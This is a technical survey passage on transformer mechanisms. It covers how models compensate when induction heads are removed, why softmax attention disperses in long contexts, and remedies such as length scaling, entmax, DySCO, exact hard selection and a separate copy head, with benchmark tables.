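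Other parts of the model can also become more active when a head is removed. Suppose a head directly adds 2 to the correct token's logit, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.5. The rest of the model must have made up the other 1.5. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when an attention layer is removed, a later one can compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this effect for single heads, including those of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text. For many heads in later layers, the models made up only part of the loss when each was removed.

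Removing larger groups of heads better shows what copying depends on. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, grouped the heads of GPT-2 small by how strongly their weights connect them. The model's five known induction heads accounted for 60.8% of its gain from copying, and the group of 30 heads that contains them accounted for 94.7%. Removing some heads in this group individually had almost no effect. The location of the removed heads also matters. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, removing induction heads from all layers weakened copying more than removing the same number from only the top or bottom half.

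Song and colleagues found evidence that induction heads read the same part of the residual stream, which would likely explain why heads can replace each other. When they swapped the query-key matrices of different induction heads, the models still copied nearly as well. Replacing these matrices with ones from random heads did much more harm. Wang found two directions in the residual stream whose removal destroyed 82% to 96% of the copying ability of six models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Backup heads presumably need these directions too, so they can't compensate. But removing the directions doesn't show which heads do the copying in an undamaged model.

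Redundancy may also explain why training a model to copy more doesn't necessarily make it better at few-shot tasks. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) compared models trained with and without added copying exercises, using the same amount of compute, at three sizes: 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Each exercise was a string of 20 random tokens followed by the same string. The exercises came before half of the texts at the start of training, and this share fell steadily to zero. They made hardly any difference on standard benchmarks. On simple few-shot tasks, the two smaller models did about as well with the exercises as without, while the largest did clearly better without them.

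Sabry and Belz then removed the strongest induction heads in each layer and measured the relative change in accuracy on the simple tasks:

| Parameters | Natural text: induction heads removed | Natural text: random heads removed | With exercises: induction heads removed | With exercises: random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
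| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The models trained only on natural text lost more accuracy. Sabry and Belz take this as a sign that these models depend on fewer induction heads, while the exercises create spare ones. The evidence for this is mixed. If we subtract the effect of removing random heads, the 0.5-billion model with exercises lost more (14.1 points) than the one without (10.4 points). A gain of 17% from removing random heads also suggests that the measurements are noisy. The largest model had fewer induction heads with the exercises (6) than without them (12), so we can only use the two smaller models to test whether more copying heads help. The exercises also replaced natural text, which made all the models worse at predicting ordinary text.

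Because other parts of the model can compensate for a removed head, a small drop in performance doesn't show that the head was idle. A large drop shows that the model needs the head's output, but the head may not be what does the copying. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, removed the top induction head from each of eight small open models and compared the damage to copying with that from removing 24 other heads one at a time. The effect was clear in some OPT and Pythia models but weak in GPT-2 models. Removing the feed-forward network in the same layer did about as much damage or more. In Pythia-70M, removing that network lowered the copying score by 2.16, compared with 1.41 for removing the induction head.

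A feed-forward network can't read earlier positions, so it must contribute to copying by preparing or processing the information that attention heads move. Comparing a feed-forward network with a single head is also uneven, because in Pythia-70M the network has about 16 times as many parameters.

A large drop in performance after copying heads are removed shows only what that particular trained model depends on. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a separate component for copying. At 1.7 billion parameters, these models had only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models of the same size, but they were better at copying random sequences.

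## Can attention stay sharp as the context grows?

An intact copying head can still fail in a long text. Softmax gives every token some weight, and the small weights on irrelevant tokens add up as the text grows. If a head's scores stay within fixed limits, the weight of every token must eventually shrink towards 0, an effect called dispersion. Attention can still be sharp at any given length if the right token's score is far enough above the others, and the gap it needs grows only with the logarithm of the length. Several recent methods widen this gap or remove competing tokens, but they differ in how they affect heads that are supposed to blend information from several tokens.

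### Why the weights shrink

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove dispersion in a few lines. Suppose that all n scores lie between m and M. In the softmax formula for a token's weight, the numerator is then at most exp(M) and the denominator at least n exp(m). Swapping m and M gives the lower limit, so

exp(−(M − m)) / n ≤ weight ≤ exp(M − m) / n

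Neither exponential depends on n, so both limits halve whenever the number of tokens doubles.

In the simplest example, one target token has a score of 10 and all other tokens have a score of 0. The target's weight is then e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + n − 1), where e¹⁰ is about 22,000. For the target to have a weight of at least 1 − ε, the gap has to be at least

ln(n − 1) + ln((1 − ε) / ε)

| Tokens | Target's weight with a gap of 10 | Gap needed for a weight of 0.9 |
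|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 9.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 11.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 13.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 16.0 |

Every tenfold increase in length adds 2.3 to the required gap.

Veličković and colleagues also prove that a transformer's scores have fixed limits. A finite vocabulary gives finitely many starting vectors. A feed-forward network is a continuous function, so it can't turn a bounded set of vectors into an unbounded one, and an attention head outputs an average, which can't lie outside the range of the vectors it averages. The queries and keys therefore stay within limits that don't depend on the length of the text. In theory, training can keep widening these limits, but a finished model has fixed parameters, so its attention must disperse at some length. The argument doesn't cover methods such as ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to the token's distance.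 The penalty stops distant tokens from drawing most of the attention away from a nearby target, but it also makes a distant target harder to find.

How soon dispersion matters depends on the head. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the difference between the highest and lowest scores averaged 5.7 across the heads of Google's Gemma 2B, and the largest difference was 14.8. At this length, a difference of 5.7 allows a single token at most 7% of the weight, while 14.8 allows up to 99.8%. In Gemma 7B, the largest difference was 32.7, which in principle would let one token keep 99% of the weight among a trillion tokens. These are upper limits, because the target's closest competitor usually scores well above the lowest token. Still, they suggest that the sharpest heads could stay sharp in much longer contexts, while the average head could not have focused sharply on one token even in this file.

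To observe dispersion, Veličković and colleagues trained a single attention head on sets of at most 16 items. Each item had a class and a priority, and the model had to predict the class of the item with the highest priority. It was right on 98.6% of sets of 16 items, 81.3% of sets of 256, and 22.6% of sets of 4,096. With 16,384 items, its accuracy fell to 12.4%, barely better than guessing among the ten classes. The attention weights flattened as the sets grew.

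Besides dispersion, these errors could also come from the head giving the wrong item the highest score, which sharper attention can't correct. If priorities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two highest differ by about 0.06 on average in a set of 16 items, but by only 0.00024 in a set of 4,096. In the larger set, the head has to separate items much more finely than training required.

### Similar keys return an average

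The gap between scores also has an interpretation in terms of memory. An associative memory recalls a stored item from a rough or partial version of it. Hopfield networks, an early model of such a memory, do this by adjusting the input repeatedly until it settles. In modern Hopfield networks, as Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval*, the adjustment has the same form as softmax attention:

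weights: aᵢ = softmax of β(**x**ᵢ · **q**) over all stored items

new **q** = Σᵢ aᵢ **x**ᵢ

The stored items **x**ᵢ serve as both keys and values, and β sets how sharp the recall is.

Suppose that β is 10 and the memory holds (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The query (1, 0.1) gives scores of 10 and −10, so the network returns (1, 0) almost exactly. If we add a third item, (0.98, 0.2), which lies close to the first, its score is also 10. The two neighbours get half the weight each, and the network returns (0.99, 0.1), the point halfway between them. Repeating the step hardly moves this point, so the network settles on a blend that isn't one of the stored items.

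So attention performs hard retrieval when keys are well separated and soft composition when they are similar. This fits the heads that Olsson and colleagues found matching related words, since tokens with similar vectors share the weight. A long text can therefore blur attention by adding either many unrelated tokens whose small weights add up or a few tokens that closely resemble the target.

Choraria and colleagues study a model in which the context adds a bias to each stored item's score before the softmax. A bias that favours the right item widens the gap between its score and the others. In the example, adding 2.2 to the score of (1, 0) would raise its weight from 0.5 to 0.9, even though the query and the stored items stay the same.

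### Scaling the scores with length

The required gap grows with ln n, so one remedy is to multiply all scores by a factor that grows at the same rate. Scalable-Softmax does this, and *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) uses it as a baseline. If the factor is ln n itself, a target whose original score is g higher than each competitor's gets nᵍ times the weight of each competitor. In the worst case, all n − 1 competitors tie for second place. As n grows, the target's weight then approaches 1 if g is above 1 and 0 if g is below 1, so the method prevents dispersion only when the original gap is large enough.

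Multiplying the scores also changes every blend. If two tokens' scores differ by 0.1, the same multiplier gives the higher-scoring token twice the other's weight in a text of 1,000 tokens and four times its weight in a text of a million. This would harm a head that mixes tokens in fixed proportions. But it can help an induction head that averages over full and partial matches, because the scores in D'Angelo and colleagues' smoothing formula also grow with the logarithm of the text's length.

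We should therefore expect different heads to need different scaling. Vasylenko and colleagues trained a language model with 120 million parameters in which every head could learn a separate multiplier for each of 1,024 positions. The resulting curves varied a lot between heads, and a plain logarithm fitted many of them badly. Raising the logarithm to a different power for each head fitted better, but still explained only 17% of the variation.

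Veličković and colleagues instead adjust the temperature to how spread out the attention weights are. They compute the weights' entropy, which is 0 if one token has all the weight and highest if all tokens share it equally. A fitted curve then turns high entropy into a lower temperature. The method never raises the temperature, so it can't make a hard head softer. Applied after training, it raised accuracy on the priority task from 53.8% to 57.7% with 1,024 items and from 22.6% to 24.9% with 4,096.

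These gains are small, and the researchers call the method ad hoc. They also had a reason not to lower the temperature to 0. When the right item has the second-highest score, soft attention still passes on some of its information, while hard attention discards it.

### Giving irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero

Entmax is an alternative to softmax that can set weights to exactly 0. A parameter α controls how readily it does so, and α = 1 gives ordinary softmax. With the common choice of α = 1.5, the weight of token i is

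aᵢ = (max(0, sᵢ/2 − τ))²

where sᵢ is its score and τ is the threshold that makes the weights add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.83, 0.17 and 0, compared with 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 under softmax. If we add a thousand more tokens with a score of 0, the entmax weights don't change at all, because all of these tokens fall below the threshold. Under softmax, the first token's weight drops to 0.007.

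No weight can exceed 1, so the threshold in the formula is at most 1 below half the top score. Any token that scores at least 2 below the top one therefore gets zero weight, however many such tokens there are. With softmax, the gap needed to keep attention sharp depends on the context length. Entmax attention can still spread out if many tokens score close to the top, as we want from a head that averages over many good matches.

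With a fixed threshold, entmax may have the opposite problem in long texts and drop tokens that matter, because the highest score tends to lie further above the rest by chance alone as the number of tokens n grows. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore multiply the scores by δ + β(ln n)^γ before applying entmax. Each head computes its own β and γ from the current token. A positive γ makes the head sharper as the text grows, while a negative γ limits the growth of the scores so that more tokens keep some weight.

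The methods were compared on several tasks. In the recall task, small models trained on sequences of 64 tokens had to find pairs of two-token keys and values. The needle test used 420-million-parameter models trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens.

| Attention | Recall, 16,384 tokens | Recall, 65,536 tokens | Copying, 4,096 tokens | Simple needle test, 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 80.2% | 3.0% | 85.5% | 0.8% |
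| Softmax with logarithmic scaling | 90.6% | 26.7% | 95.8% | 75.2% |
| Entmax | 66.8% | 9.3% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Entmax with learned scaling | 99.0% | 95.3% | 86.6% | 97.4% |

Exact zeros alone did not help much. Plain entmax did worse than softmax on recall at 16,384 tokens, and both failed the needle test at eight times the training length. Adding learned scaling helped much more and left results on short texts about the same. On a harder needle test with 8,000 tokens, however, even the best method found only 25.4% of the needles.

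(The copying result for plain entmax needs some caution. The paper prints the same run of scores for copying as for reversing a sequence, so one of the two rows is probably a mistake.)

Copying favoured relatively soft attention. Every head in the entmax model learned a negative γ on this task, and softmax with logarithmic scaling did best. This is surprising if copying is pure hard retrieval. One possible reason is that the sequences used only 32 different tokens, so a model had to use longer stretches of context to tell apart the many occurrences of each token. Rajaraman and colleagues' constructions store such stretches as soft blends.

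*DashAttention* (Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) uses entmax only to choose which parts of the text to attend to. It divides the text into chunks of, for instance, 64 tokens and summarises each with one key. Entmax over these keys selects a variable number of chunks, and softmax then blends the tokens inside them. The chunks' entmax weights also influence the softmax, so ordinary gradient descent can train the chunk selection. With 75% of the attention removed, the method was about as accurate as full attention.

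This design performs hard selection and soft composition in two separate steps, much like the two parts of the parameters in Li and colleagues' theorem. Its weak point is the summary, which starts training as the plain average of the chunk's keys, so the chunk's score is the average of its tokens' scores. A single token with a score of 10 among 63 tokens with a score of 0 gives its chunk a score of only 0.16, which means dispersion now occurs within the summary. Training can make the average favour certain tokens, but the model has to compute each summary without access to later queries.

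### Boosting the tokens that retrieval heads find

The remedies so far either need a new model or treat all tokens alike. DySCO, which Ye and colleagues tested on lists of links, works on existing models and raises the scores of selected tokens only. As the list grew, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single step of the path fell from over 90% to about 20%. DySCO relies on their finding that retrieval heads give the right link much less weight in a long list but still rank it highly. If the ranking is still good and only the weight is low, boosting the top-ranked tokens should help.

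For each new token, the method works as follows:

1. It runs the model only as far as the middle layers, which contain the retrieval heads, and averages these heads' attention weights. It then mixes in the averages from previous steps to keep the result stable.
2. It selects the smallest set of tokens that together hold 95% or 97.5% of this averaged weight, up to a limit of 8,192 tokens.
3. It runs the whole model, adding ln β to the scores of the selected tokens in every head, where β is a number above 1.

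Adding ln β to a token's score multiplies its exponential by β. In the example with a gap of 10 and 100,000 tokens, applying this to the target alone with β = 4 would raise its weight from 0.18 to 0.47. The calculation is the same as for a context bias in an associative memory, with the retrieval heads supplying the context.

This intervention preserves blends better than changing the temperature does. It multiplies the weights of all selected tokens by the same factor, so a head that weights two of them 3 to 1 still does so afterwards, and only the balance between selected and unselected tokens shifts. But the boost applies to every head, including those meant to read other tokens, and it can't help if the retrieval heads have missed the relevant token. When the list has thousands of links, a token ranked in the top 5% also still has many competitors.

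On two demanding benchmarks with 128,000 tokens of context, DySCO raised Qwen3-8B's scores by up to 25% in relative terms. The extra pass adds about 60% to the computation for each new token. But most of the computation in such a task goes into reading the long input, and DySCO does not change that step, so the total rises by only about 4% to 6% when the model writes 8,000 tokens.

### Selecting a maximum exactly

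Boosting works when a model ranks tokens correctly but gives the best one too little weight. Mohsenvand (2026) found in *Attention at Absolute Zero* that the ranking itself breaks down in the priority task. Mohsenvand retrained the softmax model from that task and looked at the scores it gave to items of different classes. Each class had a small offset, so an item could outscore another whose priority was a few thousandths higher. Two priorities are rarely that close in a set of 16 items, so the offsets caused few errors in training and were not removed. Among thousands of items, they often determine which one scores highest.

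For this step, Mohsenvand's layer compares the priorities directly instead of using learned scores. It counts how many other items have a higher priority than each item, then selects the item with the lowest count. If the priorities are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.7, the counts are 2, 0 and 1, and the layer selects the second item. A yes-or-no comparison has no useful gradient, so training computes the answer with the exact comparison but substitutes the slope of a smooth curve when updating the parameters.

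Two further experiments separate the effect of exact comparisons from that of hard selection. In one, Mohsenvand took the softmax model and made it select the item with the highest score. In the other, a model compared priorities directly but was trained with soft counts. These are the results for sets of 4,096 items:

| How the model ranks items | Soft attention or counting | Hard selection with the same parameters |
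|---|---|---|
| Learned scores | 17.6% | 36.3% |
| Direct comparisons | 42% | at least 99.96% |

Hard selection alone therefore recovers only part of the loss, because it often selects the wrong item. Direct comparisons alone aren't enough either, because the soft count blurs them. This replication's 17.6% is lower than the 22.6% that Veličković and colleagues reported, so it is better evidence for the cause of the failure than for its exact size.

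Here is how the methods compare on the same task with 4,096 items, after training on at most 16:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Softmax | 22.6% |
| Softmax with adaptive temperature | 24.9% |
| Entmax with learned scaling, the best earlier method | 62.7% |
| Direct comparisons with hard selection | at least 99.95% |

The last figure holds for all ten training runs and every size up to 16,384 items. The layer made errors only when the two highest priorities rounded to the same value.

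The comparison is somewhat uneven because the new layer receives the priorities as exact numbers and has a built-in way to compare them, whereas the other methods have to learn a suitable score. In a language model, the relevance of a token isn't supplied as a number. The general version of the layer also needs a lot of memory and computation, because it keeps a record for every pair of items and checks each pair against every possible third item. For 4,096 items, that is about 69 billion checks, repeated for each channel and loop.

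Unlike averaging hard attention, the layer retains the number of tied items. Mohsenvand points out that as the temperature falls to 0, the sum in the softmax denominator still contains the best score and the number of items that reach it, and the layer can use both.

Tests on text also show a drawback of hard decisions, which help only if their inputs are reliable. In one test, the language model Qwen2.5-7B read sentences about who was whose parent, and the layer combined them to answer questions about ancestors. After training on contexts of at most 16 statements, the layer made no errors on contexts of 1,000, while the language model alone was right 44% of the time. But the sentences followed fixed templates, and a separate rule matched the names. With stories written by people, the language model often output relations that the story didn't state, and one false yes could affect many other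 conclusions. The layer then answered 34.6% of the questions correctly, about as many as the language model alone. When it kept the language model's confidence in each relation and chose the best-supported chain, it answered 56.5% correctly.

### A separate output for copying

*Copy-Paste Language Models* leaves the attention layers as they are and adds a second output next to the usual one. An ordinary model has to turn whatever its attention heads retrieve into a vector, and then turn this vector into logits for the whole vocabulary. The new copy head points directly at earlier positions. It compares a query from the model's final vector at the current position with keys from the final vectors at all positions so far, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. The probability of copying token v is the sum of the weights at all positions that hold v:

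P_copy(v) = Σ αⱼ over all positions j with token v

The model's prediction is a mixture of this and the ordinary output:

P(v) = (1 − λ) P_ordinary(v) + λ P_copy(v)

λ = c(1 − s)

The gate c is the probability that the ordinary output gives to a special token meaning "copy". The copy head can also put weight s on an attention sink, which reduces λ when the context contains nothing suitable to copy.

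Suppose that c is 0.6 and s is 0.5, which makes λ 0.3. Leaving the sink aside, the copy head gives weights of 0.4 and 0.3 to two occurrences of "coach" and 0.3 to one of "fare", so its probability for "coach" is 0.7. If the ordinary output gives "coach" 0.1, the mixture gives it 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.28. The training loss covers only this final probability, so the model has to learn when to copy and from where without direct supervision.

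The copy head descends from pointer networks, which appeared in 2015 and make predictions by pointing at positions in the input. Researchers used them mainly with recurrent models, often to handle rare words, and combined them with an ordinary output in several ways. A 2017 design is particularly similar to the copy head, but its only gate is a sink-like entry among the positions. Pointers became less popular because self-attention can already retrieve any earlier token.

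Adding them back improved retrieval far beyond the training length of 4,096 tokens. The test hid a seven-digit number in texts of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens, using models with 1.7 billion parameters:

| Attention in the rest of the model | Without copy head | With copy head |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 49.7% | 54.8% |
| Mostly sliding window, some full layers | 58.2% | 83.6% |
| Sliding window of 256 tokens | 14.3% | 99.4% |

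In the last row, the attention layers can read only the most recent 256 tokens, so the copy head has to find the number. It probably succeeds because each token's final vector depends only on text fairly close to it. These vectors should be much the same in a long text as in a short one, which makes them reliable keys. With full attention, the vectors may change once the text exceeds the training length, and a copy head that reads them can't correct this.

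The near-perfect score is also evidence that dispersion doesn't rule out retrieval at practical lengths. The copy head still uses a softmax over all positions. To put 90% of its weight on one of 64,000 tokens, it needs a gap of about 13.3, which a trained model can apparently approach or exceed. (It may need less, because the right token only has to come out ahead in the final mixture.)

Finding one number is an easy form of retrieval, though. On RULER, a set of 13 long-context tasks, the sliding-window model averaged 29.2% with a copy head and 7.9% without one. An ordinary model with full attention averaged 33.6%.

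The copy head may help more by improving the training signal than by sharpening attention. The ordinary output squeezes corrections for tens of thousands of logits into a vector with far fewer dimensions, and loses more than 99% of the training signal on the way back into the model. The copy head compares positions instead of vocabulary entries, so more of the signal gets through, especially early in a text. Blocking the signal from the copy head to the rest of the model removed most of the benefit. Models that read single bytes, with a vocabulary of only 257 entries, did not benefit.

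The copy head also took over work from ordinary attention heads, which explains why the number of induction heads fell from 13–15 to 4. A head counted as an induction head if its average weight on the correct token exceeded 0.3 in a repeated random sequence. On longer sequences of 2,048 tokens, the ordinary model with full attention had a loss of 13.8 on the repeated half, worse than the 10.8 from giving every token the same probability. The model with a copy head predicted the repeated half almost perfectly.

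Even a copy head doesn't have to perform hard retrieval. It adds up the attention weights of all positions with the same token, as Li and colleagues' single attention layer does, so it can predict the next token with high confidence while its attention is spread over much of the text.
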